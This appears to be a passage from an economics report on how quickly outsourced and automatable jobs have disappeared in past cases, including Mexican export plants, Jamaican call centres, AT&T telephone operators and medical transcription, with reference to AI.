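A slump is also a good time to reorganise because stopping production to install new equipment or retrain staff costs less when there are few orders to fill. Factory jobs tend to disappear in large blocks. Fort and colleagues found that 63% of the net decline between 1977 and 2012 came from plant closures, net of openings, at firms that stayed in business. Another 25% came from the disappearance of whole firms, and only 12% from cuts at plants that stayed open.

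A manufacturer with three plants might need all of them in a boom. If a recession cuts each plant to two-thirds of capacity, the firm can close one and fill every order from the other two. When demand returns, it can buy robots or import parts from China instead of reopening the third plant. All the jobs at that plant disappear in the year it closes, even if the robots and Chinese suppliers had been available for years.

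Some of these jobs would have disappeared within a few years even without the recession, but we cannot tell how many from the timing alone. Others might have survived if the firm had stayed profitable long enough to retrain its workers or find a new product.

### Was it trade or technology?

Those who blame technology for the job losses point out that factories kept producing more with fewer people. *The fall of employment in the manufacturing sector* (Hernandez, 2018) reports that output was at least 5% above its 2000 level, while employment was 27% below its 2000 level according to annual figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so output per worker had risen by more than 40%. If imports had simply replaced American production, output should have fallen along with employment.

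Fort and colleagues found that 52% of detailed manufacturing industries lost both jobs and output (measured as value added, adjusted for prices) between 2000 and 2007, compared with 23% between 1977 and 2000. Total manufacturing output grew, but computers and electronics accounted for the vast majority of that growth. Official statistics may also overstate the growth, because they miss some of the savings from cheap imported parts. The growth in total output is therefore weak evidence that trade didn't cause job losses in industries such as clothing.

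The timing also points to trade rather than technology as the main cause of the sudden fall. Labour-saving machinery had been spreading for decades without reducing employment much, while the tariff decision came just before the fall. This evidence is weaker than it first appears, though, because the share of manufacturers buying computers also jumped in the early 2000s, and more firms began using electronic networks to coordinate shipments.

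Fort and colleagues doubt that anyone can divide the losses cleanly between trade and technology. One of their examples is Marlin Steel, a Baltimore firm that made wire baskets for bagel shops by hand on equipment from the 1950s. Chinese competition pushed it close to insolvency in 2001, and it responded by automating, eventually spending $5.5 million. Its own workforce grew, but rival American basket makers then had to compete with both China and an automated Marlin. If one of them closed, it would be hard to say whether trade or technology was responsible. Pierce and Schott found a similar response more widely. Surviving plants that were more exposed to the tariff decision came to use more capital per worker.

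How quickly jobs disappeared depends less on each cause's share of the losses than on how automation and imports combined. Employment grows at roughly the growth rate of output minus the growth rate of output per worker. If both grow 3% a year, employment is flat and automation seems to eliminate no jobs. If imports then stop output from growing, employment falls by about 3% a year, even though technology is improving no faster than before. An outsourcing industry could likewise be automating rapidly while employment stays stable, as long as clients keep sending more work.

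The cause still matters for AI because, unlike software, a rival country has to recruit workers before it can take over the work. If trade caused most of the fall, the 4.2% annual rate mainly measures how fast production can move to a rival country, and machines might replace workers faster. If technology caused most of it, the rate is a closer precedent for AI, although it describes machines that firms had to buy and install plant by plant. Whichever cause mattered more, it took a severe recession on top of both to produce the steepest fall of the five periods since 1979, which was 8.1% a year over the 26 months from December 2007 to February 2010.

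## How fast have host countries lost outsourced work to rival countries?

Some host countries have lost outsourced and offshore work faster than the United States lost factory jobs. Mexico's export assembly plants cut a fifth of their jobs in the 17 months after October 2000, and Jamaica's outsourcing industry lost about a third of its jobs in roughly two years. Both lost jobs at an annual rate of more than 15%, compared with 8.1% for US factories in their worst period. But the high rate did not last in Mexico, and in both countries people dispute how much of the loss was due to rivals.

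### Mexico's assembly plants

A maquiladora is a factory in Mexico that imports parts, assembles them and exports the product, nearly always to the United States. Mexico started the maquiladora programme in 1965 to create jobs along the border, after the United States ended a scheme for temporary Mexican workers. The plants paid no Mexican duty on imported parts, and shippers returning the goods to the United States paid duty only on the value added in Mexico. US companies owned most of the plants, so they resembled captive centres more than independent contractors.

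Mexico's maquiladora plants employed 446,000 people in 1990 and 1,348,000 at their peak in October 2000, according to GAO's *Mexico's Maquiladora Decline Affects U.S.-Mexico Border Communities and Trade* (2003). By March 2002 employment had fallen by 288,000, or about 21%, to 1,060,000. That is an annual decline of 15.6% and a half-life of 4.1 years. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas puts the loss at nearly 277,000 jobs, also about 21% (Dallas Fed 2004).

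Electronics plants accounted for about half of the lost jobs. Maquiladora employment fell by 30% in Tijuana, which specialised in televisions, and by 44% in the smaller city of Nogales. In Reynosa it fell by only 5%, over a few months, and then started growing again.

The yearly averages in INEGI's *Industria Maquiladora de Exportación* (2007), from Mexico's statistics agency, show what happened next.

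| Year | Average employment | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1,291,000 | +12.9% |
| 2001 | 1,199,000 | −7.1% |
| 2002 | 1,071,000 | −10.7% |
| 2003 | 1,062,000 | −0.8% |
| 2004 | 1,115,000 | +5.0% |
| 2005 | 1,166,000 | +4.6% |
| 2006 | 1,202,000 | +3.1% |

Between 2000 and 2006, average employment fell by only 1.2% a year. INEGI counted 1.21 million jobs in October 2006, whereas fewer than 500,000 would have remained if the 15.6% rate had continued from the peak.

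Seasonally adjusted employment reached its low point in July 2003 and had regained only about 59% of the loss by June 2006, according to figures the Dallas Fed published that year. Cañas, Coronado and Gilmer (2011), in *Trade Conference Explores U.S.–Mexico ‘Common Bonds’*, report that nobody expected the lowest-paid jobs to return. Some of the jobs counted as lost may never have disappeared, because a factory that left the maquiladora programme dropped out of the statistics even if it kept operating.

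### Recession, the peso or China?

The Dallas Fed attributed more than 80% of the maquiladora job losses of 2001 and 2002 to weaker American demand and higher costs in Mexico. According to its 2004 article, when demand falls, manufacturers in rich countries cut production more at foreign plants such as maquiladoras than at home. Mexican costs had also been rising for years. The dollar lost 28% of its inflation-adjusted value against the peso between October 1998 and March 2002, and average Mexican manufacturing wages, measured in dollars, rose 45% between 1998 and 2002.

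Erwan Quintin, an economist at the same bank, argued in 2003 that the weakness of Mexican industry had little to do with China. In most sectors, Chinese exports to the United States had not done much better than Mexican ones.

Rival countries could still account for more than the 20% of losses outside the 80% figure. A stronger peso reduces employment in Mexico partly because it makes factories elsewhere cheaper by comparison, and the currencies of several Asian competitors were falling against the dollar at the time. When a firm moves from Tijuana to Malaysia because of the exchange rate, the Dallas Fed's method attributes the loss to Mexican costs, even though the work has gone to a rival.

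GAO also concluded that the US slowdown was a primary cause, but its equations only partly support this. Using data from 1980 to 2002, GAO estimated that maquiladora employment rises or falls by 3.68% for each 1% change in US GDP. GDP grew by 1.4% in 2001, according to the figures GAO had, so this equation predicts about 5% more jobs that year, before accounting for the peso.

A second equation uses American factory shipments instead of GDP and gives a 6.7% change in maquiladora jobs for each 1% change in shipments. At that rate, a 3 or 4% drop in shipments would account for the whole loss. So the recession explanation depends on the slump in American manufacturing, which was much deeper than the slowdown in the overall economy. Even the second equation may exaggerate the link, because shipments and maquiladora jobs had both been growing for most of two decades.

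In *International Competition and Industrial Evolution*, Utar and Torres Ruiz (2013) used annual records of individual maquiladoras from 1990 to 2006 to look for an effect of Chinese competition. They compared plants in industries where Chinese goods were taking over the American market, such as toys and clothing, with plants in industries where they were not, such as car parts. They adjusted for conditions in the US economy and in each Mexican state.

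Rising American demand for a product could increase imports from both Mexico and China and hide the competition between them. Utar and Torres Ruiz therefore isolated the part of the growth in Chinese imports that came from China's worldwide expansion. They found that Chinese competition reduced employment, closed plants and discouraged new ones from opening. They also report that Philips transferred work from Ciudad Juárez to China in 2002, and that Sanyo closed two of its six Tijuana plants in 2001 and moved production to China and Indonesia.

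This is good evidence that China took maquiladora jobs, but it compares industries over 17 years, so it does not give China's share of the 277,000 jobs lost in those 17 months. Nearly all of that loss had happened by January 2002, when INEGI's count was only about 8,000 above its count for March. China had joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) just a month earlier, in December 2001. Firms may have acted in anticipation, since Congress made the low tariffs on Chinese goods permanent in October 2000, the month maquiladora employment peaked. But American industrial production also began falling in 2000, which could also explain the timing.

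A third change came in January 2001, when a rule in the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) stopped Mexico from refunding duty on parts from outside North America. Some plants told GAO that their costs had risen by up to 20%. Japanese, Korean and Taiwanese companies led the move out of Mexico.

The recovery is more informative than the date of the peak. Between January 2003 and June 2006, employment grew by 25% in electronics maquiladoras and 15% in transport equipment, but fell by 16% in textiles and clothing, where low wages mattered most. In the recession of 2007–09, maquiladora employment fell by 17.4%, according to Cañas and colleagues, but plants had restored about two-thirds of the lost jobs by late 2010, much sooner than after 2002. (The later figures cover a broader group of plants.) No new competitor on the scale of China had emerged this time. The most plausible reading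 is that the slump in American manufacturing determined how fast the jobs disappeared after 2000, while rival countries had more influence over which of them came back.

### The end of the garment quotas

Clothing manufacturers had ten years' notice of a much larger change, the end of import quotas under the Multi-Fibre Arrangement. Rich countries had used these quotas to limit how much of each type of textile and garment they imported from each developing country. The quotas held back the most efficient exporters and pushed buyers towards countries with spare quota, some of which would have sold little without the quotas. In trade talks that ended in 1994, governments agreed to abolish them in stages.

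According to *Adjusting to the MFA Phase-Out* (Bhattacharya and Elliott, 2005), importing countries had to free 16% of their textile and clothing imports, by volume, in January 1995, another 17% in 1998 and 18% in 2002. The remaining 49% stayed under the old system until 1 January 2005.

Even this overstates how much importing countries did early. They could choose which products to free first, and the official list included goods that had never had quotas, so they began with those. Such goods made up about a third of American and European imports. Few quotas that actually restricted trade ended before 2002, and most of the adjustment was still to come.

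The 2002 stage gave some warning of what would follow. Between 2001 and 2004, American imports of the newly freed products from China increased from $1.9 billion to $8.4 billion, and China's share rose from 15% to 46%. Imports of the same products from Mexico fell by 11%, from Bangladesh by 42% and from Sri Lanka by 48%. Buyers were also preparing to use fewer suppliers. By early 2005, the American retailer J.C. Penney had cut its supply chain from 5,000 plants in 51 countries to 1,800 plants in 23.

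*Sewing Success*, a World Bank study of nine developing countries by Lopez Acevedo and Robertson, found that between 2004 and 2008 garment employment rose in Bangladesh, India, Pakistan and Vietnam, and fell in Honduras, Mexico, Morocco and Sri Lanka. The ninth country was Cambodia. Many forecasters had expected China to take work from nearly everyone else once the last quotas ended. Bangladesh had looked like one of the main victims of the 2002 stage, but its employment grew despite three years of falling sales in one market.

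Wage differences explained only 13% of the variation in export changes, so the work did not simply go to the country with the lowest wages, as many had assumed. Lopez Acevedo and Robertson think that government policies for the garment industry, type of ownership and the ability to take on more of the production process may have mattered more.

Bhattacharya and Elliott had similarly pointed out that many retailers wanted to hold little stock, so they valued suppliers that could deliver on time and handle everything from buying cloth to packing the finished clothes. China's terms of entry to the WTO also let importing countries limit sudden surges in its textile exports, which gave other exporters temporary relief.

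World clothing exports grew from $252 billion to $366 billion in those four years, so the countries were competing for shares of a growing market. A country's exports also did not reliably indicate what happened to its jobs. Sri Lanka's exports rose while its garment employment fell, partly because its firms moved into more valuable work that needed fewer low-skilled people. In Honduras, exports, jobs and wages all fell.

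### Mexico's garment jobs left before the deadline

Textile and clothing plants in Mexico's maquiladora programme employed 42,000 people in 1990 and nearly 300,000 in early 2001. By December 2005 they employed 174,000, according to the Dallas Fed's 2006 article. That is a fall of 41% in just under five years, or about 10% a year. At that rate, employment would halve in six to seven years.

The decline was fastest well before the quotas ended. GAO's counts fall from 295,000 in July 2000 to 224,000 in March 2002, or 15% a year. Between January 2003 and June 2006, a period that includes the final deadline, the decline was 16%, or less than 5% a year. Losses may have sped up during 2005 without changing the average much, but the deadline does not seem to have caused a collapse like the one in 2001.

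The Dallas Fed article mostly blames a different trade policy. From 1994, NAFTA let Mexican clothing made from North American materials into the United States duty-free, which briefly made Mexico the largest supplier, ahead of cheaper producers. The United States gave Caribbean and African countries some of the same benefits in 2000, and China joined the WTO in 2001.

To test this, the Dallas Fed modeled Mexican garment employment from wages and American clothing output, using data from 1980 to 2000, and applied the model to 2001–03. The model predicted that employment would keep rising sharply if Mexico kept its NAFTA advantage, but its prediction without that advantage was close to what happened. The test covers only three years, and the model cannot separate Caribbean competition from Chinese. But if the model is roughly right, much of the fall reversed a boom that had depended on Mexico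 having better access to the American market than its rivals. Even after the losses, Mexico had far more of these jobs than before NAFTA.

Few of the garment jobs had come back by 2006. Lopez Acevedo and Robertson found that other industries in Mexico seem to have absorbed the workers, while the jobs lost in Honduras were harder to replace.

### Jamaica's call centres

Employment in Jamaica's outsourcing industry had fallen to about 40,000 by July 2026, from a peak of 60,000–65,000 in 2023–24, according to Wayne Sinclair, then president of the industry association (Jamaica Gleaner, *Global services workforce in decline*, 2026). The industry sells mostly call-centre work to North American clients, who value Jamaica's English-speaking workers and its location. It grew as outsourcing replaced garment factories in the island's free zones, and it became the country's second-largest employer.

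A fall from 60,000 to 40,000 in two years is a decline of 18% a year, with a half-life of 3.4 years. But the figures are round, and Sinclair's successor, Yoni Epstein, dated the 60,000 only to "a few years back". If that means three years, the rate is 13%. *BPO Transition* (Page, 2026), a newspaper column, gives a smaller loss, from about 62,000 workers to under 50,000 in two years, which is at least 10% a year.

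Other measures also show a serious contraction, but they don't establish its size. *As BPO contracts, workers must prepare for change* (Gyles, 2026) reports that the number of outsourcing companies fell from more than 90 to about 70 in the two years to March 2026. *Jamaica Call Center Sector Sheds US$220M, 5,000 Jobs* (Williams, 2026) reports 5,000 job losses in the year to March 2026.

Industry leaders offer several explanations for the job losses. Epstein blamed low productivity that had made Jamaica uncompetitive, Hurricane Melissa in October 2025, and low unemployment that left few people to hire. Sinclair said many of the jobs had been at large global companies that moved work to countries with better incentives (Jamaica Gleaner, *20,000 outsourcing jobs lost, but AI not to blame, say experts*, 2026). Page adds that some of the contracts went to human agents in Guatemala, Colombia or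 the Philippines.

The decline began in 2024, before the hurricane, so the hurricane cannot have started it, though it may have persuaded some clients to leave sooner. Scarce labour is a plausible cause. If a contractor cannot replace the agents who leave, its Jamaican workforce shrinks and it has to send calls elsewhere, even when clients want the same number answered.

Little of the work has come back so far. *QA* (Sharma, 2026) reports on a plan to win back 10,000 jobs, half the number lost. *BPO leaders bullish despite decline in employment numbers* (Hines, 2026) reports that by October, industry leaders were confident of returning to $1 billion in annual earnings, but only if Jamaica moved beyond traditional call centres and adopted AI. Those changes could restore the revenue without restoring all the jobs.

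### Did AI contribute?

Epstein said in July 2026 that several things had caused the job losses but that artificial intelligence "isn't one of them". He runs one of Jamaica's largest outsourcing companies and was trying to restore investors' confidence, so he had a reason to play down AI. But he also had access to the industry's census and presumably knew where some of the contracts had gone.

Page disputes the denial. She argues that AI reduces what clients spend on human support, and that clients then concentrate the remaining work in the places with the best combination of cost and quality. A contract could therefore move from Jamaica to human agents in Colombia partly because of AI. She cites a projection by the consultancy Gartner that AI would cut contact-centre labour costs worldwide by $80 billion by 2026, and a Salesforce survey in which the share of service organisations using AI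 agents rose from 39% to 66% in a year.

Neither figure is about Jamaica. The first is a projection. The second comes from a company that sells AI agents, and it measures how many organisations use them, not how many calls they handle. Page's mechanism is reasonable, but it needs evidence from Jamaica's clients, for example that they now buy fewer hours of human work across all countries. Williams also lists AI among the causes, alongside local costs and the return of work to client countries.

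The revenue figures are also inconclusive. The industry's earnings fell by only 10% in 2025, to about $900 million, while employment fell by a third over two years. That looks like each worker handling more business, as we would expect from automation, but the periods don't match. Government figures give a different picture. *BPO’S US$220-M SLIDE* (Rose, 2026) reports a $220 million drop in the industry's spending, which Page dates to the year ending in March 2026 and puts at 22%. If 5,000 jobs disappeared that year from a workforce of 50,000 or more, employment fell by at most 10%, less than spending did.

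On this evidence, relocation explains at least part of Jamaica's loss. AI may also have contributed, but nobody has shown how much. Total demand for human agents would be a better indicator of AI's effect than Jamaica's share of that demand. Philippine outsourcing employment was still growing in 2025, so at least one of the named rivals was adding jobs while Jamaica was losing them.

### Why work can leave faster than it arrived

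Suppose a contractor answers calls for an Ohio bank from Montego Bay and also has a call centre in Bogotá. The bank documented the work and came to trust the contractor during the first move offshore, so the contractor can reuse the instructions and training materials if it moves the calls to Bogotá, where it already has a building, supervisors and data links. It still has to find and train agents, but the bank may not need a new supplier, which avoids many of the delays that contracts can cause.

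Sinclair's account of global companies moving work out of Jamaica fits this description, as does J.C. Penney's withdrawal from 28 countries. A retailer can leave a country by placing larger orders with factories it already uses elsewhere. A later move like this may need only spare capacity in an existing industry, whereas the first move offshore required a new industry in the host country.

High staff turnover makes it easier for companies to leave a host country. One expert told GAO that turnover in some Mexican border cities had reached 80% a year at the height of the boom. At that rate, a plant could shrink by a fifth in about three months just by not replacing workers who left. Turnover fell sharply once jobs became scarce, so plants would have shrunk more slowly this way as the slump went on.

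A rival can recruit enough workers more quickly if it is much larger than the country losing the work. The Philippine industry added about 67,000 jobs in 2025, so it could have absorbed all 20,000 of Jamaica's lost jobs in less than four months of ordinary growth. Utar and Torres Ruiz cite an estimate that China's export zones employed 30 million people in 2002, more than twenty times as many as Mexico's maquiladoras did at their peak.

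The largest host countries could not lose work to rivals so easily. If the Philippines lost a third of its outsourcing jobs in two years, as Jamaica did, other countries would have to recruit about 630,000 people to take over the work. That is not impossible, but it is more than a third of the jobs that offshore employers worldwide added in the exceptional boom between 2020 and 2022, when they added about 850,000 a year. Rivals could take over a small host country's work at Jamaica's pace without hiring unusually fast.

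## How fast did machines replace clerical and outsourced work before generative AI?

In the best-documented cases from before generative AI, automation didn't eliminate jobs faster than relocation did, at least at the national level, even though machines need no recruiting. Once employment in the automated job began to fall, it fell by about 2 to 4% a year, compared with more than 15% a year in the worst period for Mexico's export plants. But jobs disappeared much faster in the cities and hospitals where the machines arrived.

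American telephone operators are the best-measured case, although their work was not outsourced and most of them were employed by AT&T itself. AT&T made its own equipment and had no contract to renegotiate, so it faced fewer obstacles to automation than a bank that buys customer service from a contractor in Manila. Data entry in Barbados and medical transcription were closer to modern outsourcing, but they are much less well documented.

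### Ninety years to replace the operators

Almon Strowger invented automatic telephone switching, which connects calls without an operator, in 1889. Over the next 25 years, only a handful of independent telephone companies adopted it. AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it neither saved much money nor improved the service. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. By 1930, 32% of its telephones had dials, and by 1940, 60% did. The last local operators, on California's Santa Catalina Island, stopped connecting calls in June 1978.

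Feigenbaum and Gross used company records to work out why this took so long. One reason is that AT&T's machines didn't match human operators on speed and accuracy until about 1917. AT&T then began advising its local subsidiaries to switch their big cities to machines.

Switching was also hard to automate early on because it was tied to nearly everything else AT&T did. In a large city, callers asked the operator for an exchange by name, followed by a four-digit number, and they couldn't enter a name on a dial that had only digits. AT&T eventually printed letters beside the digits so that callers could dial the first three letters of the exchange. Operators also timed calls and wrote the billing tickets, so AT&T needed another way to do both. Each conversion required new telephones and directories, and sometimes a new building. AT&T also had to teach its customers to dial and get regulators'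 approval to change its prices.

Feigenbaum and Gross capture the problem in a simple model. A product requires several activities, and each activity combines a task of its own with one task that they all share, such as switching. Automating either task lowers the running cost of the activity by α/2. Using the same kind of technology for both tasks, whether manual or automatic, lowers it by β, because the two then fit together. If an activity would cost 1 without these savings, there are three cases to compare:

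- everything manual: 1 − β
- only the shared task automated: 1 − α/2
- everything automated: 1 − α − β

If α is 0.3 and β is 0.2, automating only the switching would raise costs from 0.80 to 0.85, even though the machine is cheaper than the operator. Changing everything would cut running costs by more than a third, to 0.50, but the company would have to pay for the changes, and AT&T had to invent several of them first.

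After 1919, city size mattered most. A network with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, so a city with 45,000 subscribers has about 22 times as many subscribers as a town with 2,000, but about 500 times as many possible connections. If the cost of manual switching grows with the number of connections, so does the saving from replacing it. By 1940, AT&T and the independents had at least partly converted 98% of the 50 largest cities in the sample, but only 31% of those ranked 101st to 500th and 7% of the rest. Santa Catalina Island had about 2,000 inhabitants when it converted.

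The Depression and a wartime copper shortage also slowed the programme, but neither lasted long enough to explain much of the delay. AT&T's position as a regulated monopoly doesn't seem to explain it either, since Britain took from 1912 to 1976 and Australia from 1912 to 1991, under different rules. But state-owned postal services ran the telephones in both countries, so we can't tell from this comparison whether competition would have sped up the change.

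### What happened when a city converted

The local subsidiary typically prepared for two or three years, and then engineers switched the lines to the new equipment in a few minutes. Similar cities often converted at very different times. In Massachusetts, Lawrence converted in December 1924, but Lowell, another manufacturing town ten miles away, did not convert until March 1939.

Feigenbaum and Gross used these differences to measure the effect on jobs. They dated the conversions from AT&T records and local newspapers, and counted operators in the censuses of 1910 to 1940. Their main comparison covers 2,845 cities with no more than 100,000 people, where a conversion usually affected everyone at once. They compared changes in the 261 cities that converted by 1940 with changes in the others, allowing for differences in population. The number of young women working as operators had been rising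 in the cities that were about to convert. After a conversion, it fell by 50 to 80% and did not recover.

The number of operators of all ages fell by less, nearly 50%. Telephone companies still needed people for long-distance, information and emergency calls, and they preferred experienced operators for this harder work. They also hired more clerks and mechanics, so total telephone employment in a converted city fell by only about 30%.

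Little of this was visible in the national census totals. Between 1920 and 1930, while AT&T was converting nearly a third of its telephones, the number of operators in the American telephone industry rose by 35%, from 135,000 to 182,000. Telephone use grew faster than machines replaced people. By 1940 the number of operators had fallen to 153,000, a decline of 1.7% a year and a half-life of about 39 years.

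The mix of people who had the jobs also changed a lot, which the total doesn't show. The number of operators who were young, white, American-born women, the group AT&T mainly hired, fell from about 108,000 in 1930 to 42,000 in 1940, or 8.9% a year. The number of all other operators, most of them older women, rose from 74,000 to 110,000. Automation was one reason for the change, but the Depression also reduced hiring, and more teenagers were staying in school.

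High turnover, up to 40% a year according to internal AT&T memos, made the cuts easier. At 40%, a company that stopped hiring when it began preparing a conversion would lose 64% of its operators in two years and 78% in three, which is close to the measured fall. Exchanges used temporary staff in the final months before a conversion. But attrition could not have accounted for all the cuts, because many operators who would have stayed lost their jobs.

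### Operators ten years later, and the women who came after them

Historians usually struggle to follow women between censuses because so many changed their surnames when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross solved this with family trees on FamilySearch, a genealogy website where users attach census records to their ancestors. They traced about 27,000 telephone operators to the census ten years later and compared them with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods.

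Few operators stayed in the job for long even without a conversion. In cities that kept manual switching, an operator was about 24 percentage points more likely than a comparable neighbour to be working as an operator ten years later. A conversion reduced that figure by about 8 points, or a third. The women who had been over 25 fared worst and were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Among operators of all ages who still worked, a conversion lowered the average pay of their occupations by about 5%.

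A 1933 government survey covered 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were working for the telephone company again, 33 had found work in other industries, and the remaining third had done neither.

For young women who reached working age after a conversion, the estimated effect on employment is almost exactly zero. But the margin of error is about 0.8 percentage points either way, and the lost operator jobs would have employed only 0.66% of young women, so the estimate alone can't rule out a loss of that size. The evidence on where they worked is more convincing. Operating's share of young women's employment fell by 1.5 points, while the combined share of secretarial and restaurant work rose by 1.3 points. Most of the new secretarial jobs were in local industries that had not employed secretaries before.

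However, Feigenbaum and Gross found that in the cities where the Depression hit hardest, young women's employment did fall after a conversion. So whether later cohorts avoided harm seems to have depended on whether other employers were willing to hire.

### Typing America's paperwork in Barbados

In the early 1980s, North American companies began sending large amounts of paperwork to the Caribbean to be typed. *Offshore Information Processing in Barbados* (Bibby, 1997) describes the work done on one island. Its largest information-processing company, Caribbean Data Services, had over a thousand staff and was set up by American Airlines to process data from its tickets. At another firm, NDL, about 300 people entered details from warranty cards filled in by American shoppers, averaging 13,000 keystrokes an hour. A third, Offshore Keyboarding, processed courier records for companies such as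 FedEx and UPS, and prepared text for academic publishers including Oxford University Press.

Some of these offices were captive centres and others were contractors, but both offered cheaper labour. A skilled data-entry operator in Barbados earned $2.50 to $3.25 an hour, while an American doing similar work earned $7 to $8.

Employment in the industry fell in 1996 after several years of rapid growth, according to *The Sustainability on International Business Services in Barbados* (Haynes, Lewis and Peter, 1997). The three, who worked at the island's central bank, attributed the closure of a company called Donnelly and the slower expansion of Caribbean Data Services to technological change. They don't specify the technology, but software that reads scanned text is a plausible candidate, since it replaces typing directly.

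The industry probably did not lose most of its jobs, although the workers at Donnelly lost theirs all at once. World Bank figures put the industry's workforce at 2,300 in 1995, and Bibby gives about 2,500 for 1997. The two counts may not cover the same companies, so they can't be used to calculate a rate of decline.

Technology was probably not the only cause of even this limited decline. Haynes and colleagues report that the Ontario government's efforts to keep jobs at home had affected Canadian firms that processed insurance claims on the island. Rival countries were also taking the simplest typing work. The parent company of Offshore Keyboarding had moved data entry from Barbados to Mexico and China, where wages were so low that it could pay two or three people to type the same text, then compare their versions to find mistakes. Staff in Barbados still checked quality. A company executive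 told Bibby that low-end jobs were going away while high-end ones were increasing.

The government of Barbados hoped to follow India into software. Some Indian firms had moved there from data entry, including Datamatics, which started as a data-entry contractor in 1975 and was writing software for banks and telephone companies by the mid-1990s. But Barbados had too few programmers. Its most promising new software company, a joint American and Indian venture, brought most of its staff from India.

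The Caribbean's later growth came from different work. In 1996 the World Bank saw potential for 20,000 to 30,000 jobs in the region in work such as claims processing, airline ticketing and transcribing records. Jamaica alone eventually had at least 40,000 outsourcing jobs, but most were in call centres. When data entry began to shrink in Barbados, there was little sign that call centre work would replace it. Bibby found hardly any growth in telephone sales on the island in 1997, although one foreign company was planning a customer service centre.

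### Medical transcription: from typing to correcting

Doctors have long dictated their notes for someone else to type. In the early 2000s, a medical transcriptionist listened to the recording on a headset, paused it with a foot pedal and typed the report, according to Shniper, an economist at the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Some worked for hospitals and doctors' offices, and others for contractors in the United States or India.

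Speech recognition changed the work before it eliminated most of the jobs. The software writes a first draft, and the transcriptionist corrects it against the recording. Chavis (2011) reports in *An Uncertain Future* that some vendors and others in the industry were already suggesting that software could end the need for transcriptionists. But a study published that year in an American radiology journal found at least one major error in 23% of the reports that doctors produced with speech recognition, compared with 4% of those that went through a transcriptionist.

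Correcting drafts is now the most common form of medical transcription work, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Medical Transcriptionists*. The Bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2005* counted 90,380 transcriptionists in the United States, and that number has roughly halved since. The table combines the 2005 count with the Bureau's later ones.

| Group | Start | End | Decline a year |
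|---|---|---|---|
| All transcriptionists | 90,380 (2005) | 49,530 (2020) | 3.9% |
| All transcriptionists | 49,530 (2020) | 48,680 (2022) | 0.9% |
| All transcriptionists | 48,680 (2022) | 42,000 (2025) | 4.8% |
| Hospital transcriptionists | 39,650 (2005) | 13,460 (2017) | 8.6% |
| Hospital transcriptionists | 13,460 (2017) | about 4,600 (2025) | 12 to 13% |

The rates for the last few years are rough. The change between 2020 and 2022 is smaller than the sampling error. The 2025 total comes from a different series that includes self-employed people, whom the earlier counts leave out, so the number of employees may have fallen faster than the table shows. The 2025 hospital figure covers all hospitals, while the earlier ones cover only general hospitals, so the table also understates the decline in hospitals.

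Hospitals cut these jobs more than twice as fast as the country as a whole, but some of the work moved elsewhere, and American contractors probably took over part of it. Business support companies employed 8,260 transcriptionists in 2005, and a broader group of contractors and temporary-staff agencies employed about 12,600 in 2025. Contractors therefore gained at most about 4,300 jobs on net, while hospitals lost 35,000. The contractors were automating too, so they may have taken over more work than this gain suggests.

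The American figures do not include the people who did the work in India. One transcriptionist with 16 years' experience told Chavis that competition from India was driving down pay. If much of the work moved there, automation explains less of the American decline than the table implies, and it replaced workers more slowly than 4% a year.

### Electronic records and pay

Electronic health records reduced dictation as well as typing, because doctors who fill in forms by clicking boxes have less to dictate. A 2009 law offered American doctors and hospitals federal money to adopt these records, so many changed systems while speech recognition was also spreading. This makes it hard to separate the effects of the two technologies.

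Staff numbers can fall more slowly than the amount of work, as they did at Lancaster General Health, a hospital system in Pennsylvania. In 2011 its transcription manager told Chavis that the department was doing 75% of the work it used to do, mainly because of electronic records. Its staff had fallen only 11%, from 74 in 2007 to 66. The department had trained 15 of its transcriptionists to transfer information into the new records and remove errors, and the manager expected much larger cuts.

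A small contractor could lose work more abruptly. Carole Gilbert, who ran a transcription company, had to downsize after two of its hospital clients moved to speech recognition. Her workload also became less predictable, so her staff had to work flexible shifts. Two such decisions may affect a large share of a small company's income, even though they don't show up in national statistics.

Employers could also cut costs by paying less. Gilbert reported that some transcriptionists had gone from 9.5 cents a line for typing to 3.5 cents a line for correcting. To earn the same amount, they had to correct 2.7 times as many lines an hour as they had typed, and Gilbert thought the productivity targets were unrealistic. But the head of a larger company said in *Evolve or Be Left Behind* (Chapman, 2016) that wages had stayed basically the same over the years while the rates clients paid had declined.

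The official wage figures fit something between the two. Median hourly pay rose 39%, from $13.98 in 2005 to $19.43 in 2025, but consumer prices rose by about 65%, so its purchasing power fell by roughly 16%. That is much less than the 63% cut in Gilbert's rate per line. Either most transcriptionists got through many more lines, or cuts as deep as the one she described were unusual. The typical transcriptionist at a contractor or staffing agency earned 29% less in 2025 than one at a hospital, so the shift away from hospital employment probably reduced the median as well.

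Hiring fell before headcount did. At a state college in Florida, every graduate of the transcription course used to find a job. By about 2011 only half did, and the college closed the course.

### When customers take over the work

All three industries grew or changed slowly for years before the sharp local job losses, but only two had a stage in which workers mainly checked work done by others or by machines. In Barbados, some workers checked text that cheaper typists had entered elsewhere, and in American hospitals, transcriptionists correct machine-written text. Telephone operators had no such stage, because a caller who reaches a wrong number notices at once and can redial.

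The operators' jobs disappeared when callers started connecting their own calls. Machines did the switching, but someone still had to enter the number, and AT&T persuaded its customers to do that for free. Something similar may be happening in medicine. Doctors can now document a visit in real time with speech recognition, and some correct the text themselves, which removes the transcriptionist. So a job checking software's output may last only until the software makes few enough mistakes that the customer is willing to deal with them.

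Several transcription executives whom Chapman interviewed in 2016 doubted that this would happen. They argued that doctors had neither the time nor the training to edit their own notes, so employers would always need someone to do it. The executives had a commercial interest in saying so, but the radiology study gave them some support. They were right that the job would survive, and 42,000 people still do it. But hospitals have cut about two-thirds of the transcription jobs they had in 2017, so the need was much smaller than the executives expected.

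Official forecasters also expected too little change. One executive was reassured by a government projection of a 3% decline by 2024. Even 3% of the 2005 workforce would have been about 2,700 jobs, but general hospitals cut 2,000 between May 2016 and May 2017 alone. Total employment in the occupation fell by 15% from 2020 to 2025.

The Bureau now projects that the number of transcriptionists will fall by only 4% between 2025 and 2035. It also expects about 6,200 openings a year, or about 15% of the workforce, all to replace people who retire or change occupation. The forecast therefore depends on employers replacing nearly everyone who leaves. If they replaced nobody, the number of transcriptionists would halve in a little over four years without any layoffs.

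## Why do firms take years to change suppliers and workflows, and when do they move at once?

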